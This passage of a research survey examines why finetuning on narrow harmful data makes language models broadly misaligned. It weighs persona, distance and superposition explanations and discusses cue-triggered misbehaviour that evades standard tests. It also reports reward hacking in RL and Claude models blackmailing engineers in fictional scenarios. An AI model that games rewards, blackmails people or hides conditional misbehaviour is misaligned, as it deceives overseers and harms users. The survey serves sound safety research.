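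Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned one every time. Yet across ten answers to each test question, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. When the insecure-code model was asked to choose between its own answer and a substitute, it picked its own 97% of the time if that answer was safe and 14% of the time if it was very harmful.

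Weckauff and colleagues point out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. A frank villain would admit to being misaligned and a deceitful one would deny it, so the account can explain both groups after the fact. It would be more useful if it could predict the kind of villain from the training data. Early measurements suggest a different explanation. The directions for harmful behavior and for self-description were nearly at right angles in every model, so finetuning may be able to change one without much affecting the other.

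### Whether the model loses its grip on characters

The explanations so far assume that finetuning selects a different character and leaves the model's ability to portray characters intact. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* argues that harmful finetuning also damages this ability. In the study, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models each played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. As each character, the models answered every item of a questionnaire on moral attitudes ten times, with ratings from 0 to 5.

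After training on insecure code, all four models gave answers at the ends of the scale more often. For GPT-4o, the share of answers at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. The models' answers were also less consistent when the same question was repeated in the same role. Across the four models, a measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so most of the loss comes from finetuning on code in general. GPT-4o still performed perfectly on a simple lookup task with the same answer format, so it hadn't just stopped following instructions.

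The study also recorded the activations of one Qwen model as it read descriptions of 1,000 characters, and counted how many directions effectively carried the differences between them. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, this number is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

which equals 1 when all the variance lies along a single direction and k when it is spread evenly over k directions. In the last layer, the number was 10.5% lower after insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after secure code. Moving every character by the same amount toward villainy would leave it unchanged, so something else must have happened as well. Averaged over all the layers, however, the difference between the two datasets was only half a percentage point, and it rests on one training run for each.

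After training on insecure code, the average ratings of the model's characters moved further apart, because the model pushed different characters to opposite ends of the scale. If the model could no longer keep its characters distinct, their answers should have become more alike. "Collapse" may therefore be too strong a word for the behavioral results, since the model seems to exaggerate the characters rather than confuse them.

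Another comparison is harder to explain with the persona account. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated caring for others and fairness low. The models trained on insecure code mostly rated both high when they answered without a role, so on this questionnaire they did not resemble the toxic characters tested.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* acknowledges that both processes may occur together, and proposes an experiment to separate them by finetuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original questionnaire answers for each character. If the Assistant still became misaligned, a persona shift would not require damage to the other characters.

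## How spread depends on distance from the training data

Finetuned models misbehave unevenly across questions. After Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen coding model on insecure code, its average harmlessness score was 80 out of 100 on a question about making quick money but 99 on one about a dinner party. A model that had simply turned into a malicious character ought to misbehave wherever a question gives it the chance. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain the unevenness as ordinary generalization, which doesn't require a new character. On their account, finetuning changes behavior most on inputs that the model already represented as similar to the training data, and the effect fades as inputs become less similar.

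### Predicting misbehavior before training

Li and colleagues fully finetuned six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families, with 14 to 32 billion weights, on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice on extreme sports. They used 12 combinations of model and dataset. For test prompts, they randomly drew 2,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, and gave each one to a small Qwen model instructed to be evil. They kept the 822 prompts that got a clearly evil answer, since a prompt that leaves no room for one is a poor test.

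The distance of a test prompt x comes from the original model, before any of this training:

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

Here h(x) is the residual stream in a middle layer at the last token of the prompt, and μ is the average of h(x) over the training prompts. A prompt that the model represents much like the average training prompt has a distance near 0. A judge model scored the finetuned model's answer to each prompt from 0 to 100 for evilness. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 neighboring prompts.

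In all 12 cases, the groups closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness fell with every step away from the training data. Before finetuning, the correlation was −0.07.

The correlation of −0.73 was calculated across groups of prompts, and grouping strengthens a correlation by averaging out differences between neighboring prompts. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation across groups was −0.72. If evilness fell linearly with distance and all other variation were independent noise, a correlation of about −0.22 across single prompts would be enough to produce that. Distance would then account for only about 5% of the variation between single answers. Some of the rest would be noise in the judge's scores, which correlated at only 0.60 with a human's. Li and colleagues also report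 the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, although many other layers show the same pattern.

Another complication is that prompts differ in how much freedom they give the model. Li and colleagues had a judge rate this freedom from 0 (repeat a passage word for word) to 100 (give advice or write a poem). For the three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data also gave the model much more freedom, which leaves more room for a harmful answer whatever the model was trained on. Askin and colleagues found that prompts with more room for coherent misaligned answers get more of them after finetuning.

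For insecure code, distance had no strong link with openness, so code gives the cleaner evidence. However, the filter was not designed to remove programming requests, so some of the prompts nearest to insecure code may be requests for code. An insecure answer to one of those isn't broad misbehavior.

The correlation also depends on the distance measure. When Li and colleagues replaced the cosine with straight-line distance, the correlation changed sign in Gemma trained on insecure code. Gemma's activations nearly all point the same way (cosines of 0.95 to 0.99) but vary widely in length, so the straight-line distance between them mostly reflects differences in length.

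### Why similar prompts change together

A single weight matrix gives a reason to expect the pattern. Suppose a layer turns an input h into hW. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, point out that changing W by ΔW moves the output by hΔW, so similar inputs move in similar ways. The form of the gradient makes this more specific. In one step of gradient descent, a training input hᵢ changes W by −η·hᵢᵀgᵢ, where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Another input h therefore moves by

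hΔW = −η Σᵢ (h·hᵢ) gᵢ

If all N training examples push the output in about the same direction g, this becomes −ηN(h·μ)g, where μ is now the average training input to the layer. The size of the shift depends on how well h lines up with that average. Li and colleagues measured something close to this alignment. A transformer has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so the argument is only suggestive.

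Zhang and colleagues looked for these shifts in LoRA-trained Qwen models by comparing the activations of training and test prompts before and after finetuning. They could reconstruct a single test prompt's shift at its last token from the 128 main directions in which the training prompts had shifted, with a cosine of about 0.7 to 0.9. Test prompts whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts before finetuning also shifted more like them. In the middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in reconstruction quality, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%.

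They also tried to predict each question's harmlessness score after finetuning from the model's activations on that question before finetuning. They measured the activations along 150 random directions, fitted a regression on some of the questions and tested it on the rest. The regression explained roughly 20% to 50% of the variance in scores, and it did about as well with activations from the pretrained model, which had no chat training.

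This regression doesn't measure distance from the training data, because it includes no information about that data. It does suggest that some questions draw misaligned answers more easily than others, perhaps because of their topic or openness. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on different datasets don't go wrong on the same questions to the same degree.

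Bakman and colleagues come closest to a causal test. They trained small Llama and Qwen models on answers that were acceptable in context, such as choosing farm animals by sex or keeping research data so that others can check the results. The models also applied the behavior to similarly structured questions where it was wrong. Misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%. The rate stayed at or below 2% on the eight standard emergent misalignment questions. Rewording the test questions on another topic, privacy, reduced the effect but did not remove it, so shared vocabulary was only part of the cause.

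In the original models, the representations of a training question and a test question were almost as similar as those of two training questions. Bakman and colleagues repeated the training while subtracting the average representation of the test questions from the training questions' activations, which made the two sets less similar. Misalignment fell substantially in most cases. The models also fitted the training answers less closely (a loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94), which could account for part of the drop.

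Overlap between features may matter as well. Many researchers think that a language model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles to each other, and strengthening one feature by δ also strengthens a neighbor by δ times the cosine of the angle between them. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. Zhang and colleagues report that Minegishi's team compared training data, including the answers, with a harmful direction in the model and found that the shared geometry pushes the model's output toward harm. A dataset might therefore make a model harmful because it is close to a harmful direction, and the harm might appear mainly on test prompts that are close to the dataset.

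### Format, task and topic

Askin and colleagues separated the effect of a prompt's topic from the effect of its task. They crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing), trained a model on harmful answers from one combination at a time, and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment usually spread most strongly to prompts with the same task, and it varied less between topics. It also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both tell the user what to do. They found the same pattern in a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences, for which they could control how similar the topics and tasks were.

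Li and colleagues changed the format of the training data while trying to keep the content. They took bad medical advice, such as the false claim that a new exercise routine and dietary supplements rule out donating blood for at least six months, and rewrote it as programming tasks. They did the same with a dataset of harmless but unpopular tastes, so that a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos became the output of a function called preferred_music_style. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. The code versions produced less misalignment on the eight standard questions than the advice or chat versions, with an average drop of 52.5%.

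The distance account predicts this because the test questions are ordinary chat. But the recasting changed more than the format. Telling a worried person something false about their health looks more reckless than putting a false rule in a program, so the persona account also predicts a drop. Rewriting insecure code as advice also made the harm easier to see, which makes covert data more overt in Drake and Eberstadt's terms. For example, one rewritten answer calls the safer option "unnecessary fussiness". The unpopular tastes are a better test because the sentence about recorder solos is the same in both versions and harms nobody.

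Distance also seems to depend more on the model's own representations than on how people describe a behavior. Liu and colleagues trained four base models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how each run changed the model's support for 66 values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). The similarity between the model's activations when applying the two values predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.45, though that is well below the maximum of about 0.89 that they estimate for any measure that treats the two values symmetrically.

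### The dispute over a shared misalignment direction

If a single malicious persona causes all emergent misalignment, training on different harmful datasets should change models in the same direction. According to Li and colleagues, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reported that it does. Each direction was a difference between average activations, like Drake and Eberstadt's persona direction, and the directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

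Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with datasets in different formats.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
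| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Finetuning on bad medical advice gave a direction closer to the one from harmless tastes in chat form than to the one from the same medical content in code. The format of the training data evidently influences the direction strongly, and may matter more than whether the content is harmful.

They then deleted directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which had given misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Deleting the model's own direction reduced this rate to 1.30%, while deleting the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

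The increase is odd because deleting the insecure-code direction should have made little difference if it were simply unrelated to medical misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-32B, the deletion made no difference. Perhaps the direction helps restrain harmful answers in Olmo, but a single deletion in one model can't establish that.

Other results favor a shared direction. Weckauff and colleagues compared their six Qwen2.5-32B models and found cosines of 0.65 to 0.81 among the models trained on financial, medical and sports advice, and 0.70 to 0.72 between the medical model and those trained on legal or security data. Li and colleagues could accept these figures because most of the datasets consist of advice, but a second test is harder for them to explain. Weckauff and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize harmful answers from one model's activations,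 then applied it to another model. It beat chance for all 30 ordered pairs of models, including those with the insecure-code model.

Nadaf likewise found a cosine similarity of 0.90 among models trained on different kinds of advice, and his reckless-writer directions overlapped across fields, including code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared activation differences for toxic text and insecure code in a chat model before harmful finetuning. The leading direction for toxic text closely matched the second direction for insecure code.

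These findings may be compatible. A direction computed as the average difference between misaligned and aligned answers includes everything that differs between them, such as style and format. Suppose one model's direction is s + f and another's is s − f, where s is a shared harmful component and f is a format component of equal length at right angles to s. Their cosine is zero, even though s contributes half of each direction's squared length. So a low cosine doesn't rule out a shared component. A high cosine between the directions of two advice models doesn't prove that they share malice either, because they could share a way of giving advice.

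### Whether distance refutes the persona account

Li and colleagues also compared finetuned models with models that they had only prompted to be evil, either with an instruction or with evil answers to the eight standard questions as examples. This time they used all 2,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, because the filter had relied on an evil instruction. The table gives the correlation between evilness and distance from the insecure-code data.

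| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Average evilness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | 27.7 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 | 49.9 |
| Eight evil examples | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 | 17.5 |

They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. But their claim that prompted models show no trend with distance is too strong. The prompted models show no consistent trend, but Olmo with an evil instruction has as clear a pattern as finetuned Olmo, and Gemma has a strong pattern in the opposite direction.

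(The finetuned models' average of 27.7 also suggests that full finetuning on insecure code can affect some open models broadly, unlike the Qwen2.5-32B models that Drake and Eberstadt tested. Part of it may come from requests for code.)

In favor of Li and colleagues, if finetuning switches the model's character completely, how evil its answers are should depend on how much room a question leaves for evil, whether or not the question resembles a programming exercise. Distance from the training data can also be used to predict the spread before training. A persona that can be present to any degree in any context could fit almost any result, so defenders of the persona account need to specify when it will appear.

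The best reply is that the persona account allows for a partial switch. If training makes a malicious Assistant more probable, as the persona selection model holds, the prompt still provides further evidence about which character is speaking. A prompt that resembles the training data would then bring out the malicious character more often. An instruction to be evil, by contrast, accompanies every request, so its effect has less reason to fade with distance from a dataset. Distance also predicts only how much a model misbehaves, and doesn't explain why a model trained on insecure code praises Nazis when neither the Python requests nor the answers mention them.

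Predictability doesn't count against personas either. For each pair of domains, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the rate of a trained behavior in the training domain, p, and its rate in another domain, q, approximately satisfy

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Five models from several families fell close to the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a line to four of the models and predicted the fifth, it explained a median of 67% of the variance for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophancy. They still describe what spreads as a persona.

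The evidence counts against a complete switch of character, but it fits both the distance account and one in which a persona appears more readily in some contexts than in others. A direct test would measure how active a persona direction is on each prompt and check whether that predicts evilness better than distance does. Domingues and colleagues argue more broadly that the rival explanations are based on different data, models and training setups, so existing results can't be used to choose between them.

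### What distance leaves unexplained

Li and colleagues measure distance from the training prompts, but whether finetuning causes any misalignment depends on the training answers. The secure-code control used the same programming requests as the insecure-code data, so by this measure both datasets were the same distance from each test question. Yet training on secure code caused no broad misalignment in the original experiment.

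In a similar case, Askin and colleagues trained student models to match a teacher's probabilities for every next token, changing only the teacher and keeping the prompts and answers the same. Across four kinds of test prompt, the student gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time when its teacher had become misaligned through medical tutoring, compared with 12.8% when its teacher had become misaligned through sports summaries.

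Distance from the training data also doesn't explain why misalignment is so easy to undo. Askin and colleagues retrained misaligned models on good answers from one combination of topic and task at a time. Most combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whatever task had caused it. If finetuning mainly affected nearby prompts, training on good sports summaries shouldn't do so much to fix harmful medical tutoring. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training makes them easier to restore than to corrupt.

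Some behaviors hardly fade with distance from the training data. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first few or only the last few layers of a model, sycophancy was about as common in other domains as in the training domain.

The distance account is weakest at explaining the effects of small changes to a prompt. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, using 200 different additions, and collected 30 answers to each altered question. The additions didn't change the meaning, but the average evilness of answers to a given question varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance predicted almost none of this variation, with correlations of −0.06 to −0.12, and it did little better when they paraphrased the questions. The persona account doesn't readily explain the variation either, since a stray token is little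 evidence of a different speaker.

A direction fitted to the data did better. Let xᵢ be the original model's average activation over its answer to prompt i, μ the same average for the training data, and yᵢ the evilness of the finetuned model's answer. Li and colleagues chose the vector v that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ [(xᵢ − μ)·v − yᵢ]² + α‖v‖²

over the n = 822 Chatbot Arena prompts, where α now sets a penalty on large values of v. The product (x − μ)·v then predicts the evilness of the answer to a new prompt. Its correlation with actual evilness was 0.53 to 0.75 for random tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. However, fitting v requires scores from a model that has already been finetuned, so unlike distance it can't give a warning before training. Li and colleagues do not know why distance works for prompts that differ in meaning but fails for prompts that differ only in wording.

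## Mixed data and learned conditions

Some finetuned models change their behavior sharply when one detail of the prompt changes. Finetuning can produce this when the dataset has examples with a behavior in one context and examples without it in another.

Suppose 20% of the recipes in a dataset are poisoned fish dishes and the other 80% are sound recipes for other food. A model that pays no attention to the dish can do no better than expect poison in one recipe out of five. This uncertainty costs an average of

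−0.2·log₂(0.2) − 0.8·log₂(0.8) ≈ 0.72 bits

per recipe, and a model that recognizes fish dishes avoids all of it. In the compression account of Marty and colleagues, a condition that takes an extra 300 bits to describe (the same invented number as before) would pay for itself after about 415 recipes.

This calculation covers only poison in recipes. Neither part of the data includes a question about a fishing trip, so the calculation can't predict how the model will answer one.

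### Poisoned fish among sound recipes

Dubiński and colleagues generated recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes and 3,000 other dishes. The users' requests named each dish without labeling it as fish, so a model had to infer that from names like "Anchovy Pizza Bianca". The researchers made mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% poisoned fish recipes and finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mixture for one pass. They then asked the models the eight standard emergent misalignment questions, each in a plain version and a sea-themed one. The table gives three results for GPT-4o with 20% poisoned recipes.

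| Plain question | Misaligned answers | Sea-themed addition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | In the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Whom to invite to a dinner party | 0% | A seafood dinner party | 1.4% |
| What to do when bored | 0% | On a fishing trip | 8.7% |

The researchers hand-picked these three questions, so the results don't show the average effect. The finetuned model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, so a developer who ran only the usual tests would have found nothing wrong.

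The condition did not always hold. The main text reports no misaligned answers to plain questions with any mixture, but the appendix shows some for mixtures with higher shares of poisoned recipes. GPT-4.1 was worse, giving misaligned answers to several plain questions even with 10% poisoned recipes.

The rule "poison the fish dishes" would have fit the data perfectly, but the models learned something broader. Topics related to the sea also triggered misconduct, and the misconduct went beyond poisoning. The safe recipes could not have prevented either extension, because they were evidence only that other food should be safe and included no harmless answers about boats or fishing.

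### Insecure code among ordinary chat

Dubiński and colleagues also mixed harmful data with benign data of a very different kind. They combined the insecure code from the original emergent misalignment experiment with ordinary chat, which paired user requests from a public Anthropic dataset with answers from GPT-4.1. They asked the eight questions first on their own and then with a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

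| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, code template | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, code template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers to about 20% of such questions without any template. Replacing a tenth of the data with chat therefore removed nearly all the misalignment on plain questions. In the toy model from the second section, examples from outside the domain likewise remove the general tendency and leave the part tied to the domain. Under the template, GPT-4o was almost as misaligned with 20% insecure code as with 90%, and some misalignment remained at 5%.

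More than one string of text could act as the cue. Misalignment also rose when the question appeared inside a web application template or a Python variable, and rose more moderately when the user claimed to be a professional Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, showed the same pattern after LoRA training, and showed it again when the harmful data was bad security advice and the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

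On some questions, more insecure code produced less misalignment. When offered a single wish at any cost, for example, GPT-4o under the template gave misaligned answers most often at an intermediate share of insecure code, and less often at higher shares. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap. They do not explain the drop in detail. Models trained on more code may reply with code more often, and judges do not usually count code as misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* gives this as a likely reason why its code-trained models scored lower on misalignment than its advice-trained ones. But the average over all eight questions kept rising with the share of insecure code, so the explanation would have to apply to some questions much more than others.

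Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared four ways to prevent emergent misalignment during finetuning, and mixing in general instruction data worked best. They chose the added examples to be much more predictable to an aligned model than to a misaligned one. Dubiński and colleagues point out that this is still data mixing, so it could also leave misalignment that appears only when a cue is present.

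### Good and bad answers to the same kind of request

Learning a condition lowers the loss only if something in the request distinguishes the two kinds of example. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on datasets that apparently lacked any such cue. Each had 6,000 examples and mixed correct and incorrect answers to the same kind of request. The model became mildly misaligned on ordinary questions when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong.

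By contrast, when the benign data was chat, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, even with 90% insecure code in the mix. The lack of a cue could explain the difference, because a model that can't tell when to write bad code can only become somewhat more inclined to write it. But the benign data could also explain it, since chat examples, unlike secure code, directly train the model to answer chat questions well. The two studies also used different questions and graders, so the comparison is only suggestive.

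### Good data after bad

A developer who discovers the problem late might train the model further on good data. For OpenAI, 120 examples of secure code were enough to undo the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. OpenAI's paper reports that slightly more training left a misalignment rate of 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a rate of 0.5%.

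Dubiński and colleagues trained their misaligned models on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of ordinary chat. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to plain questions only about 0.1% of the time. With the code template, it did so 0.41% of the time, mostly on two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same template.

A rate of 0.41% is very small, about ten answers out of 2,400 across three models with 100 answers to each question. The pattern is more convincing than the rate because it also appeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after as many as 43,000 chat examples, and with a second source of benign chat.

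These findings are consistent with OpenAI's. Both groups found almost no misalignment on plain questions after retraining, and OpenAI's reported test did not include a code template. The corrective data also differed in a way that should matter, because secure code examples demonstrate good behavior in the context where the model learned to behave badly, and chat examples don't. OpenAI found that the model retrained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on health advice. Its researchers suggest that data from another domain mainly suppresses the broad misalignment, while data from the same domain does more to reverse the original training. The natural next experiment is to retrain a model on secure code and then test it with the code template.

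The order of training seems to matter a great deal. Mixing the 6,000 insecure-code examples with the 10,000 chat examples would give a dataset with 37.5% insecure code. Judging by the table above, a GPT-4o model trained on that mixture would give misaligned answers under the template more than 20% of the time, over fifty times as often as the model trained on the two parts in sequence. This comparison is rough, since the runs may have differed in length. The insecure examples in a mixture keep reinforcing the conditional behavior until training ends, whereas nothing maintains it during the second stage of sequential training. Training on chat evidently weakens the behavior even though chat contains few of its cues.

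Askin and colleagues reversed misalignment by training on good answers from topics and tasks other than those in the harmful examples. They measured the recovery on 240 questions covering 29 topics. They did not write the questions to imitate the training data, but a quarter of them used the same task as the harmful examples, such as giving advice. This is some evidence that retraining can work even when the test shares a broad feature with the harmful data.

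Quick recoveries can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-14B model with LoRA on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model recovered within 40 safe examples and stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. They tested only one base model, but the result is a good reason to check corrective data for unintended differences from the original data.

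### Clean in chat, misaligned with tools

Similar problems have appeared in training closer to what developers do. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that learned to cheat on Anthropic's own coding tasks. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), MacDiarmid's team first told the model about possible cheats, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents such as invented news articles. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats earned a reward. Besides cheating, the model became misaligned on unrelated tests.

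MacDiarmid and colleagues next gave the model safety training on chat-like prompts, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but on agentic tests, where the model carries out a task with tools, up to 70% of it remained, depending on the test. MacDiarmid and colleagues called the result context-dependent misalignment.

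It has the same structure as training on insecure code and then on chat, because the misbehavior arose in coding tasks and the corrective training used conversations. Much more of the misbehavior survived than in GPT-4o, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had trouble reproducing the first stage of this experiment with open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. The models usually learned to cheat, but they did not consistently become broadly misaligned. In the Olmo models trained on synthetic documents, most of the misalignment appeared on one test, in which a model can frame a colleague.

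Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 to cheat on a more varied set of coding tasks, without telling them about the cheats beforehand. This training did not raise either model's score on the six misalignment tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues, although finetuning on written examples did make both models broadly misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that reinforcement learning taught the models a collection of context-specific cheating strategies. The strategies carried over to some new tasks, mostly ones similar to the training tasks, and the models often failed to look for cheats elsewhere. A reader of their post suggested repeating the misalignment tests with the training prompts, in case the misalignment is conditional on those prompts.

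Good behavior can also depend on the format of the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigate why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional agentic scenarios. Nearly all of those models' safety training had consisted of chat without tools. When the researchers added tool definitions to this training and varied the system prompts, agentic misalignment fell substantially, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use for them. The researchers think the original safety training had not covered agentic situations, so the models fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story would act. They don't think the training had taught the models to misbehave when tools were present.

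But training on chat data can also change a model's behavior outside chat. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas. The dataset was fairly small (3 million tokens) and involved no tools, yet training on it reduced agentic misalignment to about zero. A model can therefore learn a condition from a difference in format, but it does not always do so.

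### Accidental cues in ordinary training data

Developers train a chat assistant on many smaller datasets, each meant to teach something different. A dataset's wording or layout can then become a cue for the behavior it teaches. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues in Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 with public training data. They used one automated search to find prompts that produced a particular kind of mistake, and another to find features of the training requests that often accompanied similar answers.

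| Cue in the request | Pattern in the training data | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | About 2,000 uses of that word, 85% of them in one coding dataset | Writes code that nobody asked for |
| LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas | Common in one math dataset, where 65% of answers use a software library | Invents output from the library, which it can't run |
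| "When did X invent Y?" | About 250 examples that reject a false claim | Denies true claims, such as Franklin's invention of the lightning rod |
| A math problem in two numbered parts | Over 100,000 examples, 93% of them with the same closing phrase | Ends with "I hope it is correct" |

The evidence is stronger for LaTeX than for formal words. Murray and colleagues report a correlation between the training data and the model's behavior for formal words. For LaTeX, they also added the notation to ordinary math problems without changing the content, and the model then used the library 50% more often and got more answers wrong.

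For the last two cases, the researchers changed the training data and trained new models. The models rejected fewer true claims about inventions when the data had fewer rejections of false claims, or when it included examples that accepted true ones. The added examples show a different response to the same form of question, so the form no longer predicts a rejection. The closing phrase became less common when the researchers added two-part problems with answers that didn't use it, and never appeared when they removed it from all the training answers.

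Some learned conditions were surprisingly specific. When Murray and colleagues put other exchanges before a question about an invention, the model denied true inventions less often, even if those exchanges were rejections. They suggest the model had learned to deny inventions when asked a short question at the start of a conversation, since the training examples had no earlier exchanges.

The cues generally persisted through two further stages of training, including reinforcement learning, though some became weaker and others stronger. They were also present in all three sizes of Tülu 3, from 8 to 405 billion weights.

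Commercial models make similar mistakes. When asked "Is 2+5=7?", Claude Haiku 4.5 denied it in all 20 trials, but it never did so when asked "2+5=7?". Murray and colleagues found no clear rule for which wordings caused this. An accidental cue is a plausible explanation, but they can't trace it because Claude's training data is not public.

Most of these mistakes are merely odd, but they matter for misalignment because harmful examples in a large training set would probably also come from particular sources with their own style. Dubiński and colleagues worry that such a style could become a cue for broad misbehavior that standard tests would miss.

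### What makes a condition learnable

Dubiński and colleagues propose that finetuning lowers the loss through both a general change in behavior and changes tied to a context. In their account, benign data then removes most of the general change but less of the context-tied changes. The explanation fits their results, but they inferred it from the models' answers and did not identify two separate changes inside the network.

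Mixing examples of good and bad behavior in the training data clearly encourages a model to learn a condition for the bad behavior, but the mix may not be necessary. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports on models trained only on harmful medical advice, where every request ended with an instruction to answer between start and end tags. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time when the test prompt included that instruction and at most 1.0% of the time when it didn't, although no training example had shown good behavior without the tags.

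When every example repeats the same unusual instruction word for word, gradient descent may tie most of the change to that instruction because it is such a strong feature. The toy model behaves this way when the domain feature is strong. But the insecure-code requests also shared a feature, since they all asked for Python, and training on them alone still made GPT-4o misbehave on plain questions. So a cue in every example is not enough to contain the behavior, and it is unclear how distinctive the cue must be.

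The model probably also needs to represent the cue before finetuning. The fish recipes are indirect evidence for this. The dishes all had different names, and the model's response to sea-themed questions suggests that it used an existing feature for fish or the sea rather than memorizing a list of dishes. But these experiments did not measure how strongly the model represented each cue beforehand, so they cannot compare strong cues with weak ones. One way to test this would be to poison recipes according to something obscure, such as whether the request contains an odd number of words. This condition would save just as many bits as the fish condition, but the parity results from the second section suggest that gradient descent might never find it.

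The number of examples needed can be small. About 250 rejections were enough to affect Tülu 3, whose training set has 940,000 prompts. Dubiński and colleagues describe another dataset in which 90 examples gave harmless personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. The prompts in those 90 examples all asked for a distinctive answer format, and the other 3,000 examples were ordinary. After seven passes through the data, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when the prompt asked for that format, and behaved normally when it didn't.

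## Changing what the training prompt says about the behavior

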